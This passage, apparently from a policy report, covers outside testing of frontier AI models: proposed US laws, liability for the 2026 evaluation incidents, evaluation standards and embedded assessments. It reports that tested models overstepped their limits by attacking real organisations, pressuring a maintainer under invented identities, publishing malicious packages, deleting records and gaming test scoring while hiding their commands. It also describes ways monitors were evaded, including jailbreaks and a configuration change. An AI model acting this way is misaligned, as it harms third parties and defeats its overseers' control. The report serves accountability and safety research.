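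This last rule protects companies from an agency that never reaches a decision, but an understaffed NSA could lose its power to hold back a model by running out of time. Developers might have little reason to answer questions quickly if the clock kept running while the NSA waited. Congress could reduce this problem by starting the clock only when the NSA has everything the developer must supply, although the agency could then delay a release by repeatedly asking for more.

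Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in July. Under the bill, a new Commerce Department official would license independent organisations to assess how AI companies work and respond to risks. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power could apply during training or internal use, whereas Gottheimer's review is tied to release.

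The table compares the arrangements by the event that ends the testing period and by what the government can do.

| Arrangement | Must developers take part? | Time | Event that ends the period | Can the government hold the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI agreements | No | No fixed public period | Public release | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Up to 30 days | Planned release to other trusted partners | No |
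| AISI access | No | Varies by model | Usually public release | No |
| EU Code and AI Act | The Act binds developers; signing the Code is optional | Full assessment before market; full report up to 15 business days late in some cases | First commercial supply in the EU | Not through prior approval, but the Commission can act afterwards |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Yes | 30 days, possibly 30 more | First release, or deployment after a substantial modification | Yes, unless it misses its deadline |

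### The case for and against mandatory review

Supporters of mandatory review argue that companies should not decide alone whether their products endanger others. After the Hugging Face incident, ten House members from both parties wrote that voluntary self-reporting and internal evaluations were not enough, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the US government defines hazard categories for nuclear facilities and safeguards for each. It proposes similar public levels for AI, with independent examiners working inside the companies.

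Gottheimer adds that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He has a good point about clearances, because the NSA can compare a model's abilities with classified knowledge of weaknesses in American systems. SecureBio or METR would not normally have that knowledge. It is less clear that the government has more capacity in every field, since CAISI is so small.

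A mandatory review would also apply equally to competitors. Under a voluntary system, a company that waits 30 days for government testers may lose customers to one that does not. If every covered developer has to wait, each risks losing fewer customers by doing so. This benefit would shrink if companies outside the law's reach, such as foreign ones, could release similar models without a review.

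The most common objection is that regulators are too slow. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) argues that the accord leading developers signed at the White House in September, which promises to place outside evaluators in their labs, is better than years of rulemaking. It also warns against holding American developers back while China continues. The accord did come together faster than any law could have, and embedded evaluators can examine a model long before release. But its commitments are voluntary, and a company is most likely to abandon them when a finding threatens an important launch, which is when the public would need them most.

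The number of models is a more practical difficulty. Between 1 and 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic alone launched at least five: Mythos 5.1, Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If all five had qualified under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would have had to review several at once, each within 30 days. The Commerce Department could limit the burden by setting a high threshold or defining "substantial modification" narrowly. Either choice would bring back the problem of exempting models from outside testing before any outsider has tested them.

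A review just before release also comes too late for the internal risks that METR describes, including incidents like the Hugging Face attack. A power to intervene during development, like the one in the Frontier Act, suits these risks better, but to use it in time, the government would need to know what is happening inside a company. Reviews at release work better for misuse by customers, and they give operators of critical infrastructure a chance to fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tools.

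A law could require developers to give the government a model for a fixed period and publish a summary of its findings, while leaving the release decision with the company. Testing would no longer depend on developers' goodwill, and outsiders could judge whether the company acted responsibly. Because the government could not block a release, a mistaken or politically motivated finding would do less harm. But the law would not stop a developer determined to release a dangerous model, so supporters of a veto would regard it as only a first step.

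A binding American law is unlikely in the near term. In September Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, argued against rushing legislation. The president's position may be shifting, since his new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. The task force has 120 days to make recommendations, which takes its work into early 2027.

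Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found the shape of future AI legislation still unclear on 1 December. Gottheimer's bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new members take office in January, although he could reintroduce it. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican members of the House.

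## Who answers for a test that goes wrong

Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities give capable models hard tasks, often with some safeguards turned off, so a test can put outsiders at risk. In the summer of 2026, several models under evaluation acted against real people and organisations. Usually one organisation had made the model and another had built the test, so people could dispute who should have restrained the model.

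Robinson (2026) notes that the incidents that summer involved different failures of containment, configuration and authorisation, and warns against treating them as one escape repeated several times. The models that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of a sealed environment. In the two cases compared here, the models used internet connections that were already open. AISI had opened one deliberately, and Irregular had left the other open by mistake.

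### AISI's cyber evaluation

From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, one established and one new, with the developers' cyber filters off. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not cover what they were allowed to do on the internet.

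AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, both in a single run, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a real maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

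AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on the morning of 28 July. Within about an hour, the team stopped the runs and isolated the machines. AISI told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August, and both organisations published accounts the next day. AISI had nothing in place to monitor the evaluation as it ran, so the alert came from its general security monitoring.

AISI accepts much of the responsibility. Open internet access had been common in such tests, and AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models but did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the task seem unsolvable within the agent's limits. Correct prompts would probably not have prevented every case, because in other runs agents went beyond the task even though they had what they needed to solve it as intended.

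### Irregular's evaluations

Irregular builds simulated networks in which several developers' models compete to find flags. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did. In one scenario, the fictional company they had to attack shared its name with a real domain. An OpenAI model broke into the real website, then found and used login details to operate it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that its engineers chose the name and that their initial check missed the real domain.

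Anthropic appears to have found the problem first. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI about the incident with OpenAI's models on 29 July. Neither company has said when that incident took place, and Irregular says only that it was contained before 30 July.

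On 6 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service during a test by Irregular, according to eWeek. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that all three developers pointed to a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular.

These incidents went unnoticed for much longer than AISI's. The earliest of Anthropic's three dated from April, and in August the company found a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed. The consequences were also worse. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and it used login details from one of them to get into a security company's systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the shared name in four runs. Anthropic reported in July that the model had extracted login details and reached a database, and added in a later assessment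 that it had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

### Which party held each duty

The table divides the work of running a safe test into seven duties and assigns them according to the parties' own accounts.

| Duty | AISI's evaluation | Irregular's evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the authorised scope | AISI, whose prompt set no rules for internet use | Irregular designed the scenarios; Anthropic says its own prompts set no limits on where to look |
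| Isolating the environment | AISI, which deliberately allowed internet access | Irregular built the environment; Anthropic says both sides could have checked it |
| Approving lowered safeguards | AISI switched off the filters, as the developers allowed it to | The developers, which supplied models with reduced safeguards |
| Monitoring | AISI | Anthropic says both sides could have reviewed the records more thoroughly |
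| Stopping | AISI, on 28 July | Anthropic stopped its own evaluations on 23 July; Irregular disabled the affected one, on an undisclosed date |
| Telling the developer | AISI told OpenAI on 3 August | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July; Anthropic found its incidents itself |
| Telling those affected | AISI, partly through the code-sharing site GitHub | Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had attacked; Irregular says it ensured that affected parties heard |

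The accounts of AISI's case largely agree, because AISI held nearly every duty. It is least clear who was responsible for approving lowered safeguards. AISI could switch off the filters because the developers trusted it to do so, and OpenAI does not say in its account whether anyone there considered the effect of combining this with open internet access. OpenAI has since promised to review how it assesses requests to switch off filters or open internet access, which suggests that it regards approval as partly its own duty.

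OpenAI and Anthropic give different accounts of who ran their Irregular tests. OpenAI describes the evaluations as Irregular's, while Anthropic describes its own as evaluations it regularly runs before a release, in environments its partner built. Responsibility for the same faulty connection may therefore have been Irregular's alone in OpenAI's case and shared in Anthropic's.

The parties also explain the connection differently. Anthropic attributes it to a "misunderstanding" with its partner, which implies fault on both sides, whereas "misconfiguration" implies fault by whoever set up the environment. Irregular writes that it unintentionally made internet access available, and it plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with customers. Irregular emphasises that the instructions gave the target's address inside its own network and that nobody told the models to attack the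 real domain. Anthropic emphasises that its prompts did not state which systems were in scope. Both accounts can be right, because telling a model where to find its target does not forbid it to look elsewhere.

Irregular and Anthropic also disagree about the number of incidents. Irregular maintains that all the disclosures refer to one issue in a single scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic reports that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents with the same root cause are still separate. Woodward's count makes more sense for the organisations attacked, because each suffered its own intrusion.

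Woodward also points out that Irregular gave no dates and named nobody as responsible for the repairs, so outsiders cannot check its claims. The Record adds that Irregular did not say whether it had notified the third parties. Irregular does give a general assurance in its post that they were notified, but it does not say who told them or when.

### How far the models were at fault

If a model would have attacked a real company even in a well-designed test, whoever trained the model shares responsibility with whoever built the test. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Irregular took a similar view of the incident with the shared name and did not think it revealed anything notable about any particular model.

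Anthropic has since changed its assessment, concluding that its models had reasoned in a biased way about whether they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. To test this, its researchers restarted the models partway through the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed that it was allowed to attack. When the researchers added clues that it was not allowed to, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 behaved almost the same when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

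Clear limits would therefore probably have helped a great deal with Opus 4.7 and less with Mythos 5. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models said, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation. But the test alone can't easily explain the difference between models that all took it.

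METR is to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently. The agreement gives METR transcripts and eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information. AISI also planned to have METR review AISI's own incident. An outside review can establish more than either party's account, especially about who knew of the internet connection. The Anthropic review would be more useful for assigning responsibility if METR also had Irregular's internal records.

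### New conditions for outside testers

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and had resumed them by 31 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the practices it now asks of every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- run tests without internet access by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation;
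- check that the model cannot escape and that it can solve the task as intended;
- state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt;
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of scope.

Anthropic wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access." If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the statement is false and may persuade a model that real systems are simulated.

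Live monitoring addresses the most serious weakness in the earlier arrangement. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts afterwards, and six of the 141,006 runs in its July review were part of the three incidents. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Reading every transcript afterwards is not enough either. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which examines a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. The live monitors reliably caught such behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

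The new practices take time, which evaluators often lack. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations, and Anthropic would now like partners to test their isolation "at length" before they start. Unless developers give them enough extra time, evaluators will have to run fewer tests or check less carefully.

The practices also give the developer more control over its evaluator. If an evaluator wants internet access for an unreleased Anthropic model, the two companies now decide together whether they could reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. This is a sensible precaution, but a developer could use it to avoid an unwelcome test. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers have internet access. AISI is trying to keep its tests realistic while limiting which parts of the internet its agents can reach,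 and it now requires staff to justify any access. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and its remaining work.

The two other promised responses have produced less in public. In August OpenAI said it would review its approach to third-party testing within weeks, including how it agrees on scope, handles login details, sets conditions for stopping a test and receives notice of incidents. It does not appear to have published the outcome. Irregular planned a white paper on safe cyber evaluations, to which OpenAI wanted to contribute. Irregular gave no publication date, and the paper does not appear to have been published by early December.

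### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October, three American agencies issued guidance that covers both cases: NIST, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
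| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Collect and keep evidence; shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before resuming |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

The guidance applies when an agent takes significant action without being told to and breaks its operator's limits in doing so. Those limits can be "explicit or implicit", so AISI's incident would qualify even though the prompt set no rules for internet use. Under the guidance, operators should still define each agent's boundaries, and doing so would have exposed the gap in AISI's prompt before the incident.

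The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, under the guidance, organisations should start or resume an evaluation only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. One risk assessment can cover many runs, so an evaluator running thousands of simulations would not need approval for each one. The guidance addresses both organisations that train agents and those that evaluate them, so a developer and an evaluator who share a test still have to agree whose leaders approve it and who carries out each practice.

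The practices go further on notice than either the AISI or the Irregular case did by July's standards. According to the National Law Review, the practices call for organisations to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the people responding to the incident. The security company that installed Mythos 5's package is an example of a non-target, since the model had no information that the company existed.

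Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance leaves victims exposed. The guidance covers victims, but it is voluntary, so they cannot demand that a company follow it.

### Who is liable

No court ruling or public contract settles who would have to pay for damage in either case, and Irregular's contracts with its customers are not public. A contract could require the evaluator to keep the environment sealed, the developer to verify this, and one of them to cover the other's losses if a third party sues. At a NIST workshop on 14 May, before most of these incidents came to light, participants identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notice and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

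A contract between the developer and the evaluator can divide the cost of a test that goes wrong, but it does not bind the victim, who never agreed to it. Suppose a model attacks another company's systems during a test, the company spends $100,000 on repairs, and a court holds the developer and the evaluator jointly responsible. The victim might recover the full sum from the developer, which would then have to reclaim the evaluator's share under their contract. If the evaluator is a small firm without enough money or insurance to pay its share, the developer could bear the whole loss.

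A victim suing for negligence would generally have to show that the defendant's failure to take reasonable care caused the damage. The National Law Review expects the federal practices to become a benchmark for reasonable care, although they are expressly not legal guidance. They carry less weight for the summer's incidents because the agencies published them afterwards. An evaluator could point out, as AISI does, that its set-up was common at the time. The victim could reply that common practice had already become unsafe, citing AISI's own view that it had been too slow to reconsider. Anthropic's decision to approach its repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone" is weaker evidence, because the company was describing how it would fix the problem and also named faults on its partner's side.

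Computer misuse laws fit these cases poorly. They typically punish people who intend to get into a system without permission, and no evidence has emerged that anyone at AISI, Irregular or the developers intended their models to attack real organisations. Data protection law may matter more where a model downloaded user data. In August, The Record reported that it was unclear whether the police or regulators had opened investigations. Neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had notified regulators or whether any victim was considering a claim.

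A claim against AISI would in effect be a claim against the British government, but AISI found no harm that would require compensation. The organisations attacked in the Irregular tests have stronger grounds for a claim, but the developer and the evaluator hold most of the evidence, including the transcripts and network logs. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions and would need those records to prove what happened. Irregular wants companies to agree before a test on how they will share transcripts after an incident. If that agreement covered only the developer and the evaluator, victims might still have to go to court to see the transcripts.

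## Attempts to agree on common stages

Developers and outside evaluators mostly settle in private contracts what a test covers, which model it uses and who keeps the records afterwards. A shared definition of the stages would settle some of these questions in advance, and several groups have published documents that go part of the way. None of these documents defines the whole sequence, from the first talks between the two parties to the tests that follow release. To do that, a definition would have to fix at least:

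- the event that ends pre-deployment testing;
- the version under test, and which of its safeguards are on;
- the working time an evaluator gets;
- the changes to a model that make a new test necessary;
- who may declare the testing complete.

OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum both use the word "stage" but mean different things by it, so agreeing only on names would achieve little.

### Conditions, disclosure and assurance

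AEF-1 standardises the conditions under which outside evaluators work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives its subtitle as "Minimum operating conditions for independent third party AI evaluations" and says its first version was last updated on 4 December 2025. Its publisher, the AI Evaluator Forum, has eight founding members, listed in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026): METR, SecureBio, Transluce, RAND, Meridian Labs, the Collective Intelligence Project, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and a Princeton project that compares AI agents. None of them develops frontier models, so AEF-1 sets out the terms that evaluators want. The European AI Office has endorsed its key provisions, which gives it some influence with companies that sell in the EU but does not make it law.

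According to the paper on access levels by Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". AEF-1 also recommends that evaluators receive, where relevant, the system prompt, information about the training process and data, the developer's existing test results, and what the developer knows about the system's weaknesses. If customers can fine-tune a model, the evaluator should be able to do so too.

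AEF-1 ties access to what the evaluator is examining, so it can apply to both a capability test on an early checkpoint and an attack on finished filters without listing stages. But two parties can accept the standard and still disagree about what access is "sufficient". Charnock and colleagues similarly criticize AEF-1 and the EU Code for not describing concretely when each kind of access is necessary. They also expect standard terms to shorten negotiations, however, which would help an evaluator that has only a week with a model.

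OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) covers what evaluators should disclose in their reports, such as the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate. Its examples, such as METR's lowered estimate for GPT-5.4, show how a score alone can mislead. If evaluators disclose how they reached their scores, readers can compare two evaluations even if the work was done in a different order. But disclosure cannot make up for tests that an evaluator had no time to run. Many of the reports OpenAI wants to standardise are also about OpenAI, so evaluators have good reason to want a say in the final list of disclosures.

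Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence readers can place in an audit. At the lower levels, auditors can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system, and they depend heavily on what the company tells them, much as METR relied on OpenAI's unverified answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AAL-1 matches the best current practice. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The researchers recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They do not consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet.

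Under the proposal, auditors would also state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse automatically when a key assumption stopped being true. They would examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, review major changes when they happen, and use software to monitor things that change quickly, such as how a model behaves for customers. A release would then be one of several events that prompt a review. However, someone has to notice that an assumption has failed, and the company will usually know before the auditors do.

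Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. It could also define terms like "final version" for the whole industry, which neither the AI Evaluator Forum nor OpenAI has the authority to do.

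### Five documents compared

The table compares five documents step by step, including the guide to automated tests from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A dash means that a document has no rule for that step, except in the AEF-1 column, which relies on published accounts of the standard. There, a dash means only that no rule appears in those accounts.

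| Step | Frontier Model Forum | EU Code | US order | AEF-1 | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on scope | Developer's threat models and thresholds | Four kinds of severe risk | Cyber capabilities, with a classified threshold | Whatever characteristics the evaluator examines | Purpose and exact ability, fixed before testing |
| Choosing the version | Limited safety training for capability tests; representative safeguards for mitigation tests | Fewest safeguards, stated only for monitoring after release | — | "Sufficient" access; fine-tuning if customers have it | Version recorded with every run |
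| Time and debugging | Days to weeks for the developer's own tests, depending on method | At least 20 business days, as an example | Up to 30 days | At least 20 business days "often necessary" for very new systems | Small trial runs first; debugging is the last step |
| Testing capabilities | First stage | Lighter tests during development, full assessment before market | Cyber only | Covered if within the evaluation's scope | Automated tests only |
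| Testing safeguards | Second stage, if the model crosses a threshold | Required, including under attack | Threshold concerns capabilities | Evaluator learns of known weaknesses, where relevant | Outside its scope |
| Reporting | Outsiders may review the developer's whole argument | Model Report to the AI Office | Officials share findings "as appropriate" | — | Interpretation is outside its scope |
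| Deciding on release | Developer judges the remaining risk | Developer decides before first commercial supply in the EU | Developer decides; the period ends at release to other trusted partners | — | — |
| Testing again after release | Occasional threat simulations, not tied to a release | Outside evaluators get access for monitoring | — | — | — |

The documents agree most closely on the need to match a test to a defined question, and they give the least guidance on what happens after release. Only the Frontier Model Forum and the EU Code have an entry in every row, and some of their entries are weak. For the period after release, the Forum only suggests running threat simulations from time to time, and Charnock and colleagues have to infer from the Code which version evaluators should get before release.

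Some words have different meanings in different columns. The US order's period ends when a developer releases a model to trusted partners, who may all be American, whereas the Code's boundary is the model's first commercial supply in the EU. A model could therefore count as released under the order but not yet under the Code.

The meaning of "evaluation" varies just as much. The Network's guide covers tests that score each answer without direct human judgement, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The Code also requires evaluators to find out whether safeguards withstand attack. A company could therefore follow every step of the Network's guide and still have much of the Code's evaluation left to do.

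"Third-party" can mean that a person comes from outside the company or that the work is independent of it. A biologist who helps a developer write its threat model is taking part in a third-party assessment as the Frontier Model Forum uses the term, but this work would hardly meet AEF-1's conditions for independent evaluation.

Several groups have tried to standardise the vocabulary. In 2025 NIST outlined a general standard for testing AI, in which an organisation would choose its approach partly according to the stage of a system's life. The outline omitted specific methods because they were changing so fast. NIST planned to pass its draft to the international standards bodies, where it would have no more influence over the text than any other contributor. The Frontier Model Forum, in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), asked for a separate appendix on advanced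 general-purpose models and pointed NIST to its own technical reports. An appendix based on those reports would have put the developers' two-stage model into an international standard.

Hurel and colleagues' paper for RUSI (2026) makes a common language and common access tiers the first pillar of a shared framework, though it defines levels AL1 to AL3 differently from Charnock and colleagues. According to the AI Security Institute, the Network's members have not decided how flexible a template for evaluators' reports should be. A strict template would make reports easier to compare but might not suit both a chemistry exam and a three-week attack on a monitoring system.

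### A hypothetical dispute over "testing complete"

A hypothetical case shows how far these documents would help. A developer gives an evaluator an early checkpoint 30 days before release. Their contract covers dangerous biological capabilities and the final safeguards against misuse. By day 10, both parties have found that the checkpoint is below the developer's capability threshold, and the developer announces that testing is complete. It finishes its misuse filters on day 26 but does not give the evaluator access. The evaluator objects that half of its work has not begun.

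The Frontier Model Forum's approach favours the developer, because the second stage starts only if a model crosses a threshold. The weak point is the use of an early checkpoint, since the model could have crossed the threshold with twenty more days of training. Even if the checkpoint had crossed it, the Forum would let the developer decide whether outsiders should take part in the second stage.

AEF-1 supports the evaluator on access. The checkpoint lacked the final filters, so the evaluator could not assess them, and its access was not "sufficient" for the agreed scope. The evaluator could cite this in its report or decline to give a verdict on the safeguards. But AEF-1 does not govern release, and it would bind the developer only if the contract incorporated it.

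The EU Code comes closest to settling the dispute. Charnock and colleagues cite its Appendix 3.3, which requires the assessment to show how well safeguards work, including under adversarial pressure. If nobody has tested the filters, the assessment is incomplete. It is less clear who must test them, because Charnock and colleagues assign the task to outside evaluators in one place and to the companies that sign the Code in another. The developer could argue that its own staff may do it, but the Code generally requires outside evaluators unless the developer qualifies for an exemption, which supports the opposite reading. Even if the evaluator is right, enforcing the Code is up to the AI Office, which does not approve models before release.

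The US order and the Network's guide would not help, because the order's threshold concerns cyber capabilities and the guide leaves out attacks on safeguards. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the day 10 finding would expire once further training changed the model, but no developer has to follow the proposal.

The parties would therefore have to define in the contract when testing is complete. They could require either that the evaluator has tested the release candidate with its final safeguards on, or that the developer has published a list of what remains untested. In this case, the filters are finished four days before the release. The evaluator could run a short test in that time, and the developer could then either postpone the release or disclose that the test was short.

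### The case against organising tests around releases

A rival proposal is that outsiders should stop organising their work around release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that many risks depend on how a company uses its models internally. Outsiders have mostly tested checkpoints through an interface, which reveals little about internal use. The same model can be fairly safe in one part of a company and dangerous in another, depending on its tasks, its permissions and who is watching it. These arrangements change constantly, so a copy of them made for a remote evaluator may be out of date before the tests end.

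In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access similar to that of employees who do comparable work, usually in the company's offices. The paper recommends starting with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the limits on what those agents can access, and the alignment of models throughout their lifecycle. Working on site can also be safer for the developer, because sensitive material stays on its own machines. Banks and nuclear plants already have on-site inspectors. The European Central Bank's inspectors, for example, work in a lockable room with read-only access to a bank's systems.

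METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system with which Anthropic monitors its internal agents, and found several weaknesses:

- Changing a single setting made an agent's activity appear to come from somewhere other than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which made monitoring much less likely.
- Because of a bug, the monitors missed the work of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do part of its task.
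- Simple jailbreaks reliably fooled the monitors, even when METR had warned a monitor about the attack.

METR described the problem with the setting as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A test of the model alone, however long, would not have found it. But the pilot covered only some of the monitors, and METR's account does not mention any test of whether alerts reached a suitable reviewer in time to prevent harm.

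### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The second embedded assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. This was far more than people could read in that time, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run.

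METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked, and that stealing the answers was less important. Moving the answers elsewhere to prevent a repeat would therefore not remove the main motive.

Being on site let the investigators ask how OpenAI had put together the data and get a more complete set of transcripts when the first had gaps. But an estimated 10% of the agents' activity was still missing from the records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had used techniques that made the recorded commands and results differ from what had happened. The investigators could not query the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly.

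The incident also shows that monitoring can have an important gap even when it misses little traffic overall. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the cyber evaluations that led to the attack. An embedded evaluator could have asked, before anything went wrong, which activity was being missed, whereas METR and Redwood arrived afterwards.

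### Access and evidence

One objection to embedded assessments is that access alone is not evidence. A company can truthfully announce that outsiders work in its offices without telling the public what they tested or found. The Hugging Face investigation partly supports this objection, since the investigators spent six days inside OpenAI and did not get a complete record. Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may also come to share its assumptions.

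Charnock and colleagues propose conditions on how evaluators use their access. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, with their findings, the supporting evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. If the developer refused a request for information, it would have to tell the evaluators why. A senior employee would be accountable for the response, and serious problems would go to the board or a similar body.

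These conditions would answer most of the objection if companies accepted all of them. The pilot at Anthropic also shows that access can produce evidence others can check, because a developer can repeat an attack on a monitor. However, the paper mentions an exit clause that would let a developer withdraw before publication. That might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would make the published reports look better than the full set of assessments. Evaluators could limit this bias by announcing each assessment when it starts, so that people would notice a missing report.

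Developers have other reasons for caution. Evaluators on site may overhear trade secrets and later go to work for a competitor. The paper suggests a waiting period like the one-year restriction on some senior American bank examiners. A court could also order evaluators to hand over what they found, as happened with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. While assessments remain voluntary, only the companies that agree to them take on these legal and reputational risks.

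Embedded assessments would also burden evaluators, because few organisations can do this work and staff who spend months at one developer cannot test another's model before its release. Unless the field grows, these assessments could shorten the pre-deployment tests they are meant to complement.

### The September pledges and what followed

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. The AI Evaluator Forum also endorsed the idea and set out minimum conditions for such assessments to be credible.

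The pledges have led to some concrete arrangements. Anthropic chose Accenture for an embedded assessment and agreed to let METR investigate its four cyber incidents. METR and Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring, and in November OpenAI signed its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access, which these arrangements do not yet provide. METR's investigation at Anthropic is temporary and concerns past events, and its November agreement with OpenAI provides for two assessments. However, those assessments focus on a training run, so the outside evaluators' work does not have to wait for a launch date.

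Some laws also set deadlines that do not depend on a release. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law. Under a fixed schedule, a company cannot avoid scrutiny by keeping a model internal, but a model can change a great deal between annual audits. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose adding targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes.

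A draft EU rule would give public officials similar access. The AI Act mentions access through interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which supports the change, the draft specifies that these means include a model's parameters, the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The European Commission could then evaluate models from inside a company without relying on a chief executive's pledge.
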